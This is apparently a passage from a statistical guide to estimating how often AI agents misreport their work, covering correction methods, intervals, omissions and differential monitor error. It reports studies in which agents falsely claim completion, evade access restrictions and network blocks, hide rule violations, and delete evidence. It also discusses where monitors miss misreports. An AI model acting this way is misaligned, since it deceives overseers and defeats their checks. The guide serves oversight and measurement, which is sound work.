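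misreport rate in subsample + (1/J) × (flag rate among unverified reports − flag rate in subsample)

The Rogan-Gladen correction is the PPI++ formula with λ equal to 1/J. The variance is U-shaped in λ, and the λ that minimizes it can't exceed one, because it is a share multiplied by a difference between two rates. For any monitor better than chance, J is between zero and one, so 1/J is at least one. PPI, which sets λ to 1, is therefore at least as close to the minimum as the Rogan-Gladen correction, and a worse monitor moves the correction further from it.

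For the example of 600 simple random checks, the four methods compare as follows. The standard errors use the company's true rates:

| Method | λ | Estimate from the example | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified reports alone | 0 | 4.5% | 0.81 points |
| PPI++ or Tenenbein's estimate | 0.37 | 4.1% | 0.73 points |
| PPI | 1 | 3.4% | 0.95 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.8 | 2.4% | 1.70 points |

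With this monitor, both PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction are less precise than using the verified reports alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction has about twice the standard error, so it is only as precise as checking roughly a quarter as many reports and ignoring the flags. Lee and colleagues favour the correction because it is robust to drift, but they also found cases where it doesn't improve precision. They tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The corrected estimate would not have had a lower variance than the human votes alone with any of the seven, though it did with one judge on an easier benchmark.

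Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the best PPI++ estimate and the maximum-likelihood estimate have the same variance in large samples, and that no other well-behaved estimator from the same data has a lower variance. An overseer with ordinary flags therefore would not get a more precise estimate by replacing Tenenbein's 1970 method with PPI++. PPI++ is more useful when a monitor produces a numerical score, because it can use the score without first dividing reports into strata.

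Chen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated sets of 2,000 items, of which an average of 20, 100 or 200 were verified. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%, and ran each combination 1,000 times. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

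They found a similar ranking in real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. With a tenth of the votes as the verified subsample, fewer than 50 for each pair of models, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is nearly the whole possible range.

These simulations don't cover the company's situation. Its misreport rate is 4.1%, below the lowest rate tested, and its monitor raises far fewer false alarms than any of the simulated judges. The proof applies at any misreport rate, but only when the sample is large enough to contain many misreports. A random sample of 100 "done" reports would contain about four overclaims, and the monitor would have flagged about two of them. An estimate of the monitor's sensitivity from so few cases is nearly useless, and changing λ can't fix that.

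### Intervals when few misreports turn up

The standard errors so far rely on a symmetrical, bell-shaped approximation, which is poor for small counts. For the 8 false reports among 400 unflagged ones, it gives a 95% interval from 0.6% to 3.4%. The interval should extend further above the 2% estimate than below it, because a low rate has more room to be higher than lower.

An *exact*, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the probabilities of the counts directly. Its upper end is the misreport rate that would produce eight or fewer misreports in a sample of 400 only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate that would produce eight or more only 2.5% of the time. For 8 in 400, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%, or about 150 to 660 overclaims that the monitor missed among the 17,000 unflagged reports.

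The monitor's sensitivity is equally uncertain. If it caught 400 overclaims and missed 150, its sensitivity is 73%, but if it missed 660, its sensitivity is 38%. The company shouldn't say its monitor catches 54% of overclaims without giving this range.

An exact 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time and usually more often, so it tends to be a little wide. The Wilson interval is a common alternative that contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but can fall slightly below that in some cases. For 8 in 400, it runs from 1.0% to 3.9%. Arawjo simulated many methods on samples of fewer than 100 and recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion. It suits routine reporting, but the exact interval is better for an overseer who must not overstate the evidence, for instance in a safety claim.

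Neither one directly covers an estimate that combines strata. One simple approach is to calculate an interval for each stratum and then combine the intervals. For the upper limit, the company takes the distance from each stratum's rate to the top of its interval, multiplies it by the stratum's share and squares the result. It then adds up the squares, takes the square root and adds that to the estimate of 4.1%. For the lower limit, it does the same with the distances to the bottom of the intervals, but subtracts the result from the estimate. With exact intervals, this gives a range of about 3.0% to 6.0%, compared with 2.8% to 5.5% from the symmetrical method. The difference is largest at the upper limit, which matters most to an overseer deciding whether the rate is acceptable.

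The symmetrical method fails if the company finds no misreports among its 400 unflagged checks, because the formula then assigns that stratum a variance of zero. The total estimate would be 2.2% with a standard error of 0.19 points, as if the company had proved that the monitor missed nothing. The exact interval for 0 out of 400 is 0% to 0.9%, so the monitor could still have missed as many as about 150 overclaims.

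### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The company would draw 200 reports from its 200 verified flagged ones, allowing repeats, and 400 from its 400 verified unflagged ones in the same way. It would then recalculate the rate, repeat both steps thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Fiedler resamples the verified and unverified items separately when both contribute uncertainty. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) extends the procedure to PPI, including the choice of λ.

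The bootstrap is most useful when the formulas are awkward, as when reports cluster in sessions or have many different weights. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, for example, resampled 82 whole papers 10,000 times, because pairs of points about the same paper aren't independent. Each time, it also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so that the interval included the uncertainty in the correction.

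The bootstrap does worst when counts are small. It only resamples reports already checked, so if the company found no misreports among its unflagged checks, every resample of those checks would also contain none. With 8 misreports in 400 checks, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.5%, and its upper end is too low. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all the simulations and advises against them for samples below 100. A sample of 400 with only 8 misreports has much the same weakness. The overseer should have at least a few dozen misreports, spread over the strata that contribute most of the variance, before relying on the bootstrap.

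Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels to apply PPI. That minimum is far too low for rare misreports, since 15 random "done" reports from the company would contain less than one overclaim on average.

A *Bayesian* interval combines the data with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each rate was before the checks. If the company considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible for the unflagged stratum, this is like adding one imaginary misreport and one imaginary accurate report. The average estimate becomes 9 in 402, or 2.2%. If the company had found no misreports, the estimate would be 1 in 402, which corresponds to about 42 missed overclaims instead of zero. The company can then draw random values for both strata from the resulting distributions, combine them using the usual shares, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

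The Bayesian approach never gives a negative rate. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) presents a Bayesian correction developed partly because existing methods could return impossible estimates. The approach can also account for verification mistakes by giving each of the verifier's error rates its own prior.

With few data, the prior can considerably affect a Bayesian estimate. Evans and colleagues simulated 20 patients, each examined ten times by fallible doctors, with a true disease rate of 12%. The maximum-likelihood estimate was 10%, while a Bayesian analysis that began by treating all rates as equally plausible gave an average of 13.8%. Such a prior has a mean of 50%, so it pulls low estimates upward. An overseer who expects misreports to be rare can instead use earlier months' verified reports as the prior, giving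 them less weight if the agents or tasks have changed. The overseer should choose that weight before seeing the new results and publish the interval calculated without the prior as well, so readers can tell how much of the precision comes from this month's checks.

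## How to tell overclaiming from underclaiming

The estimate of 740 overclaims covers only the company's "done" reports. The overseer also has to count underclaims to learn whether agents overclaim or underclaim more often.

### Gross and net error

*Gross error* is the share of reports that are false in either direction. *Net error* is the share left after underclaims have cancelled out overclaims:

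gross error = (overclaims + underclaims) ÷ all reports

net error = (overclaims − underclaims) ÷ all reports

Net error is the reported completion rate minus the true completion rate. Tasks correctly reported as done count toward both rates, so they cancel. This leaves the share of tasks that were overclaimed (reported done but unfinished) minus the share that were underclaimed (finished but not reported done).

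An overseer can sometimes find the net error (overclaims minus underclaims) without checking any individual report. If agents reported 500 refunds and the payment provider's ledger shows 480, overclaims exceed underclaims by 20. But there could be 20 overclaims and no underclaims, or 100 overclaims and 80 underclaims. To find the gross error (overclaims plus underclaims), the overseer has to match each report to a specific refund.

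The net error can be zero even when many reports are false. If the company's agents had made 740 underclaims as well as 740 overclaims, the reported completion rate of 90% would have been correct, but 1,480 reports, or 7.4%, would have been false.

Survey statisticians use the same two measures when they interview people twice. Ghosh (2011), in *Reinterview*, calls them the gross and net difference rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 Census Content Reinterview Survey Evaluation Report* uses the gross rate to assess how reliable census answers were, based on phone reinterviews with a sample of households. An overseer should keep the minus sign that Ghosh's net rate drops, because without it the rate gives the size of the imbalance but not its direction.

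### Checking the "not done" reports

All 88 misreports the company found in its 600 checks were overclaims, because it checked only "done" reports. Checking only claims of success can reveal only overclaims, even if the agents mostly underclaimed.

Until the company checks some "not done" reports, any number of the 2,000 could be underclaims. Even if the figure of 740 overclaims were exact, the net error could be anywhere from −6.3% to 3.7%.

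Suppose the company verifies 100 "not done" reports at random and finds that the agent had finished the task in 5 cases. Each verified report stands for 20, so the estimate is 100 underclaims. Adding these to the stratified estimate of 740 overclaims gives a gross error of 840 in 20,000, or 4.2%. Subtracting them gives a net error of 640 in 20,000, or 3.2%.

The standard error of the overclaim estimate is 0.69% of 18,000 reports, or about 124 reports. For underclaims it is 2,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 44 reports. The variances add again, even though net error subtracts one count from the other, so the combined standard error is √(124² + 44²), which is about 131 reports or 0.66 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.5% for the net error and from about 2.9% to 5.5% for the gross error.

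Five underclaims is a small count, so the symmetrical interval is only approximate. The exact interval for 5 in 100 runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, or roughly 30 to 230 underclaims. Combining exact intervals by the method described earlier gives a net error between 2.0% and 4.9%. This interval and the symmetrical one both lie above zero, so the company can conclude that overclaims outnumber underclaims.

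Underclaims also have costs of their own. Someone may repeat work that the agent has already done, for instance by issuing a second refund.

With both counts, the company can estimate an error rate for each kind of outcome. Agents called 28% of unfinished tasks done and 0.6% of finished tasks not done (100 of 17,360). Net error depends on these two rates and on how many tasks agents finish. Suppose the next month's tasks are easier and agents leave only 400 of 20,000 unfinished. At the same rates, they would make about 112 overclaims and 113 underclaims. The net error would be almost zero, although agents would still call 28% of unfinished tasks done.

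### Published counts of both kinds

In tests that required agents to declare success or failure, overclaims were far more common than underclaims. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine combinations of model and software controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 675 attempts at tasks such as stacking bowls, and a hidden program checked the outcome. The paper's results add up to 74 overclaims and 2 underclaims. About 30% of the claims of success were false, compared with 3% of the claims of failure.

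In another 354 attempts, the agent made no claim, usually because it had run out of tool calls or simulated time. Lyu and colleagues count these separately from false claims. Nine of these attempts had succeeded, so an overseer who treated silence as "not done" would count 11 underclaims instead of 2.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in desktop programs. The stronger agent used the model qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker one was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

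| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of completion | 64 | 118 |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |
| Share of completion claims that were true | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Share of failed tasks claimed as complete | 90% | 48% |

The stronger agent's completion claims were more reliable, but it gave less warning when it failed. It claimed completion in 64 of its 71 failures. In the other seven, it ran out of steps six times and a content filter stopped it once.

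The stronger agent made no underclaims, since it never declared failure. The weaker agent solved 113 tasks and claimed success on 96 of them, so at most 17 of its 142 declared failures can be underclaims. Both agents therefore overclaimed far more often than they underclaimed.

The stronger agent claimed to have completed 331 tasks and solved 290, a difference of 41, but it overclaimed on 64. The difference is smaller than the number of overclaims because the agent also solved 23 tasks without claiming completion. About 20 of these were probably impossible tasks that a preliminary check had correctly refused, which the benchmark counts as a success. Comparing totals gives the net error only if every run ends in a report of "done" or "not done".

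Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability made the agent unwilling to report trouble. Their evidence is weak, because the agents also differed in their instructions and software. The stronger agent was prompted to use the failure command only for unrecoverable errors and not to second-guess the preliminary check. That check wrongly let through seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but still claimed to have completed it.

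The weaker agent's 142 declared failures may not be voluntary admissions either. It made no completion claim in 147 runs, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit. If these are largely the same runs, the agent rarely declared failure before running out of steps, and the software may have recorded some of the failures automatically.

Some false claims about details are neither overclaims nor underclaims. For example, an agent can give the wrong cause for a bug without making its work look more or less complete. Yang and colleagues found that 235 of the unfaithful claims in their coding reports, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository. The other 30.7% are not necessarily underclaims, since some may be errors of detail like the misdiagnosed bug.

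### Finding actions that agents never mentioned

Checking reports can't reveal an action that no report mentions. To find unreported actions, an overseer needs a *sampling frame* (the list from which a sample is drawn) other than the reports. Financial auditors face the same problem with omitted records, which can't be found by sampling recorded items, according to *AS 2315*, an audit-sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor can instead sample shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

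For AI agents, the equivalent of shipping documents is the log. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide which kinds of action a report should disclose, such as deletions, payments, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions.
2. List every action of those kinds from logs that the agent can't edit.
3. Draw a random sample from the list, putting rare or dangerous kinds in separate strata, and record each action's chance of selection.
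4. Read the report for each sampled action, and record whether the agent disclosed the action, left it out or denied it.
5. Weight the results by the chances of selection to estimate the share of actions that agents did not disclose.

Sampling is often the only quick option. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that reviewing its "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months.

The log of an agent's actions has to be complete and detailed enough to check the agent's reports against. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between *action coverage*, the share of relevant actions that appear in a log, and *record fidelity*, the share of recorded actions with enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the result. An overseer could then sample the action but couldn't judge whether the agent had described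 it accurately.

The list also has to exclude actions that the agent didn't take. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents doing airline customer service. In 68% of them, the listed actions included some taken by the grading program, which had replayed the correct solution through the same system. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. An overseer sampling from these records would blame agents for not mentioning actions they never took.

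### How the rate differs from a rate per report

The result is a share of actions, so it isn't comparable with the company's 4.2%, which is a share of reports. Suppose an overseer logs 3,000 deletions in a month, and a random sample of 300 includes 24 that agents didn't disclose. The omission rate is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 12%, and the estimated total is 240 undisclosed deletions. If each affected task had four of these deletions, they are missing from 60 reports, or 0.6% of 10,000.

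A task with four undisclosed deletions is more likely to turn up in the sample than a task with one. To estimate the number of affected reports, the overseer can look up how many undisclosed deletions each sampled task contains and divide each deletion's count by that number. Each deletion found in a task with four would then count as a quarter of a report.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) started from agents' actions in this way. They gave agents ordinary tasks with simulated obstacles, such as missing files and blocked web pages. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity, such as getting around an access restriction. There were about two such actions per affected run, and agents disclosed 51.1% of them in their final reports. The reports omitted 41.0% of the unsafe actions that agents successfully carried out.

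These figures don't determine how many runs had an incomplete report. If each affected run had exactly two unsafe actions, the share of these runs with at least one undisclosed action could be as low as 49%, if agents hid both or neither, or as high as 98%, if they usually hid one. Partial disclosure does occur. In one run, an agent evaded a network block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. Its final answer mentioned the evasion but not the saved instructions.

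Disclosure also varied with the software around the model. With GPT-5, it ranged from 54% in one agent program to 86% in another.

### Omissions and denials

An overseer should record omissions separately from denials because, of the two, only denials are misreports. Smyth and colleagues similarly separated omissions from explicit overclaims.

The balance between overclaiming and underclaiming can vary greatly. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classified 177 final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Agents falsely reported compliance in 60, left the violation out in only 2, described the action without calling it a violation in 49, and disclosed the violation in 66, often with a justification. Omissions may be rare partly because of how the categories were defined, since an agent that claims to have followed every rule has usually left out the violation as well.

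An agent can disclose a problem and still describe it inaccurately. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file could run in place of a software module with the same name. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these trials, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In some of those reports, they falsely denied that the code had run. In some trials, the agent also deleted or overwrote the file showing that the code had run, which made the final state of the workspace misleading, but independent file-system logs still contained the evidence.

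### What reports on real coding work leave out

Agents leave most of their actions out of their reports, though usually for ordinary reasons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with logs from real coding sessions. In the 5,115 sessions they could compare, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the logged actions.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report could cover at most 7% of a 59-action log. An agent that truthfully wrote "I updated all twelve files" would get credit for only one update. Many logged actions are also file reads and searches, which few developers would want to hear about.

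An omission rate is more useful when it covers only actions that matter. The full collection of 355,942 actions included 1,148 that matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting shared code. An overseer could learn more from checking the reports for all of these, or for a random sample of them, than from the 9.4% figure.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report without its log and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored each list from 0 (no overlap with the log) to 1 (a perfect match), and the average was 0.20. This score has the same limitation, because a list of four actions can score at most 0.13 against a log of 59.

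Their attempt to count false claims was less successful. A language model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported by the log, but the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 56%. Where they disagreed, the model had usually been too lenient. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only text searches of the test files. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3%.

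The researchers also compared the order of action types in the plan, log and report from each of 2,327 sessions. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (correlation 0.55). The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it doesn't show that any particular claim was false. But an overseer could put sessions with large departures from the plan in a separate stratum and check more of their reports.

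## How to compare agents when the errors differ between them

An overseer may want to know which of two agents misreports less often, or whether a new model reports more accurately than the one it replaces. Comparing how often a monitor flags each agent's reports can give the wrong answer, even though the same monitor can read every report from both. If the monitor catches most of one agent's misreports and misses most of the other's, the agent with fewer flags may misreport more often.

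### Equal and unequal error rates

Measurement error is *nondifferential* if its rates, given the truth, are the same in every group compared. For a monitor and two agents, A and B, this means that two equations must hold:

P(flag | misreport, agent A) = P(flag | misreport, agent B)

P(flag | accurate report, agent A) = P(flag | accurate report, agent B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the first term is the probability that the monitor flags a report, given that it is a misreport by agent A. Together, the two equations mean that the monitor has the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents. If either equation fails, the error is *differential*. The terms come from epidemiology. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls errors about who has a disease nondifferential when they are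 equally likely for people who were and were not exposed to a suspected cause.

The same definitions apply when an overseer uses agents' own reports to measure how many tasks they completed. Suppose agent A finishes 90% of its tasks and agent B finishes 85%, and neither reports a finished task as unfinished. If both call 28% of their unfinished tasks done, as the invented company's agents do, their reported completion rates are 92.8% and 89.2%. A still looks better, though its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.6. If A instead calls 10% of its unfinished tasks done and B calls 60% of them done, the reported rates are 91% and 94%, and B looks better. These error rates can differ widely in practice. Sediqin and colleagues measured rates from 25% to 63% on one benchmark.

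When the overseer uses a monitor to measure misreporting, the monitor's errors can have the same effect. Suppose 5% of A's reports and 8% of B's are misreports:

| | Agent A | Agent B, same error rates | Agent B, lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True misreport rate | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correct flags, share of all reports | 4.0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
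| False alarms, share of all reports | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Flag rate | 5.9% | 8.2% | 5.0% |

When the monitor's error rates are the same for both agents, the 3-point gap in true rates appears as a 2.3-point gap in flag rates. An agent's flag rate equals one minus specificity, plus Youden's J times its true rate. One minus specificity is the same for both agents and cancels in the subtraction, so the gap is multiplied by J, here 0.78. If the monitor catches only 40% of B's misreports, B's flag rate drops to 5.0% and B looks like the more accurate reporter. In this example, the order reverses whenever the monitor's sensitivity for B is below about 51%.

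Differences in specificity can distort the comparison more than differences in sensitivity, because most reports are accurate. Suppose agents A and B both misreport 5% of the time and the monitor catches 80% of each agent's misreports, but its specificity is 0.98 for A and 0.95 for B. It will flag 5.9% of A's reports and 8.8% of B's. If specificity were equal, the monitor would have to catch 80% of one agent's misreports and only 23% of the other's to produce a gap that large.

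### When error hides a difference and when it creates one

Epidemiologists have a rule that nondifferential error, meaning error at the same rates in both groups, biases a comparison towards no difference. The statistician Irwin Bross showed in 1954 that a test for a difference between the groups remains valid under such error but is less likely to detect one. With the monitor in the table, an overseer would need about 1.8 times as many reports from each agent to be as likely to detect the gap as with perfect measurement.

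*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* states the rule in the form closest to a comparison of agents. When a study sorts patients into those who responded to a treatment and those who didn't, nondifferential sorting errors pull the estimated effect towards zero, provided that they are independent of other errors. A monitor likewise sorts reports into two kinds, and the overseer normally knows which agent wrote each report. Under these conditions, the rule extends to any number of agents, because every gap between them shrinks by the same factor. J must also be above zero, because a monitor with a negative J would reverse every comparison.

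Outside these conditions the rule can fail, and *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* calls it a common misconception that nondifferential error always biases an estimate towards no effect. For example, Dosemeci and colleagues showed in 1990 that with more than two groups, errors in the group labels can exaggerate some of the differences. Suppose the oldest of three versions of an agent misreports 10% of the time and the two later versions 2%, with 1,000 reports from each. If the records attribute 200 of the oldest version's reports to the newest, the newest appears to have 40 misreports in 1,200, or 3.3%, and looks worse than the middle version although the two are equally accurate. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a review of studies of workers exposed to exhaust fumes, warns that this happens especially when errors move people between categories that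 are not adjacent.

Another exception is when one fault causes errors in both the grouping and the outcome. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of a study that takes both exposure and illness from the same questionnaire. An agent's log can cause the same problem if it is used to determine both what the agent did and whether its report was true. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether agents that run tests misreport less. Of 2,000 runs, half included tests, and the true misreport rate is 5% with or without them. A tenth of the logs are missing, equally often for true and false reports, and the overseer's software counts each missing log as a run without tests and a false report. The apparent misreport rate is then 5% for runs with tests and 22% for runs without.

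The bias can also go the other way when an overseer has only group averages. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that labelling errors make the groups' exposures look more alike but leave their disease rates unchanged, so the same difference in disease seems to come from a smaller difference in exposure. Suppose one team gives 20% of its tasks to a new agent and has a misreport rate of 4%, while another gives it 80% and has a rate of 7%. A 3-point difference in misreport rates over a 60-point difference in use suggests that switching entirely from the old agent to the new one would raise the rate by 5 points. If the records name the wrong agent for a tenth of tasks, the teams' apparent shares are 26% and 74%, and the estimate rises to 6.25 points. An overseer who has a record for each report should compare reports directly instead.

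Even where the rule applies, it describes only the average over many samples. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* cites a simulation in which individual studies often overestimated an effect despite nondifferential error, and did so more often when the true effect was smaller. With 600 reports from each agent in the table and equal error rates, the difference in flag rates would exceed the true difference of 3 points in about one sample in three. An overseer therefore can't assume that the true difference is at least as large as the difference in flag rates.

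### How the same monitor comes to have different error rates

Differences in how agents word their reports are one likely cause of differing errors, since confident closing messages misled the judges that Advani tested. Differences in the agents' tasks are another. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misreports about coding and 50% of those about research, whichever agent wrote them. If 80% of agent A's misreports concern coding but only 20% of B's do, the monitor's overall sensitivity is 82% for A and 58% for B. The error is differential in the totals even though it is nondifferential within each kind of task. Comparing the agents separately on coding and on research removes the problem, if the task labels are right. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* similarly warns that when a study adjusts for other differences between groups, errors in the adjustment variables can create an apparent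 effect where none exists, although independent errors in the exposure and the outcome should not.

A monitor's sensitivity also depends on how many false claims each misreport contains. If a monitor catches any one false claim half the time, and its chances of catching different claims are independent, it will flag 50% of reports with one false claim but 87.5% of those with three. It will therefore catch a larger share of misreports from an agent that makes several false claims in each than from an agent that makes one at a time. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem when correcting for the defects their monitor missed. They had measured its sensitivity as the share of distinct defect patterns it found, but the correction needed the share of defective conversation turns it flagged. They therefore treat their result, that the true defect rate could be three to six times the flagged rate,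 as only a rough order of magnitude.

### Reusing one agent's error rates for another

The Rogan-Gladen correction can remove a monitor's bias if the overseer knows the monitor's sensitivity and specificity for the agent being monitored. Measuring them takes verified reports, so an overseer may want to measure them once, on the current agent, and reuse them for its replacement. Fiedler tested this shortcut on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice exam questions. A larger model judged their reasoning without seeing the letter they chose, and the answer key showed which answers were correct. In this experiment, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted.

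In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model by 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, Fiedler obtained these estimates of the gap:

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Both models corrected with Qwen's error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Each model corrected with its own error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
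| PPI++, using labelled answers from each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The uncorrected estimate was already in the wrong direction, and the shared correction made it much worse. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma therefore treated almost every rejected answer as wrong, when many were right.

When both corrections use the same sensitivity and specificity, the gap between the corrected rates is the raw gap divided by J. With Qwen's J of 0.38, a raw gap of −0.127 becomes −0.33. A shared correction can make the gap larger, but as long as J is positive, it cannot change which model has the higher rate. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 5.9% of A's reports and 5.0% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 5.0% and 3.9%, which is right for A but less than half of B's true rate of 8%.

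Choosing another formula doesn't help. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes the same correction if it uses labels from one model to estimate another's accuracy. PPI++ did better in biology only because it used labels from both models. Even then, it estimated the gap at about three times its true size, and its interval excluded the true value.

For comparisons between two models, Fiedler proposes checking each model's J and the difference between them, ΔJ. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the analysis should not use the same error rates for both models. Both checks showed clear problems in biology, where Gemma's J was close to zero and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

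An interval for ΔJ that includes zero is weak reassurance, though. In mathematics, the true gap between the two models was only 0.003. The intervals for ΔJ included zero with both judges Fiedler tried, but the shared correction still favoured Qwen by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other, and the intervals for both of these estimated gaps excluded zero. In engineering, with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction turned a true gap of 0.012 into 0.208. The interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.04, although the judge's specificity clearly differed between the models, by 16 points, because an opposite difference in sensitivity partly cancelled this out.

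This weakness of ΔJ is more serious when misreports are rare. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 for agent A, and 0.82 and 0.96 for agent B. J is 0.78 for both, so ΔJ is zero. But if each agent misreports 5% of the time, the monitor flags 5.9% of A's reports and 7.9% of B's, and the shared correction widens this false gap from 2.0 to 2.6 points. An overseer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

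Measuring these differences also requires the overseer to verify reports from both agents, which is much of the work the shortcut was meant to avoid. A small sample may still not reveal a difference. Among 200 random reports from each agent in the earlier table, A would have about 10 misreports and B about 16. If the monitor caught 8 of the 10 and 6 of the 16, the exact intervals for its sensitivity would be 44% to 97% for A and 15% to 65% for B. These intervals overlap, even though the monitor's true sensitivity for A is twice that for B.

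Fiedler tested two small models that answered most of their exam questions correctly, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to agents' reports. Some of the judge's apparent errors may be correct judgments, since a model can choose the right letter after poor reasoning. Dividing by J follows from algebra and applies to any binary monitor.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reused error rates in this way. It measured a single sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) for its judge on 164 labelled pairs of criticisms, then used them to correct comparisons between two human reviewers, two AI reviewers, and a human and an AI. It estimated that pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 20.9% of the time, against 3.4% for two humans. If the judge tends to match AI-written criticisms because they sound alike, the 20.9% figure is too high.

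One way to test such a result is to calculate how much the error rates would have to differ to account for it. By a rough calculation, the AI reviewers would overlap no more than humans do if the judge wrongly matched about 18% of dissimilar AI pairs, which seems unlikely given the measured rate of 3.2%. The study's smaller difference, between 5.1% for human-AI pairs and 3.4% for human pairs, would disappear if the judge wrongly matched 4.7% of dissimilar human-AI pairs. The study labelled too few pairs to detect such a small difference in error rates.

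### OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5

Developers often support claims about honesty with flag rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a monitor checked the written reasoning behind a large set of responses representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so these rates cover more than misreported actions. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall.

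The correction needs the monitor's false-alarm rate, which OpenAI doesn't give. It can be worked out from precision and recall, but only with the share of the validation set that was deceptive, which OpenAI doesn't give either:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (deceptive share ÷ non-deceptive share)

The results below are therefore inferred from the published figures and are not OpenAI's own estimates. They assume that the monitor's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models, and the same in real use as in the validation set.

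| Deceptive share of validation set | Implied false-alarm rate | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 19 |

If more than about 9.6% of the conversations in the validation set were deceptive, the monitor's implied false-alarm rate exceeds 2.1%, the rate at which it flagged gpt-5-thinking's responses. The correction would then give gpt-5-thinking a negative deception rate, which is impossible. If half the set was deceptive, as is common in test sets, the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest responses there and must have behaved very differently in real use. Either deceptive conversations were rare in the validation set, or the error rates measured on it don't apply to real use.

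Applying the 81% precision to both models would also be a mistake. If 5% of the responses in the sample used to measure that precision were deceptive, and the error rates were the same for both models, about 79% of o3's flags would be correct but only 51% of gpt-5-thinking's, because gpt-5-thinking would be deceptive less often.

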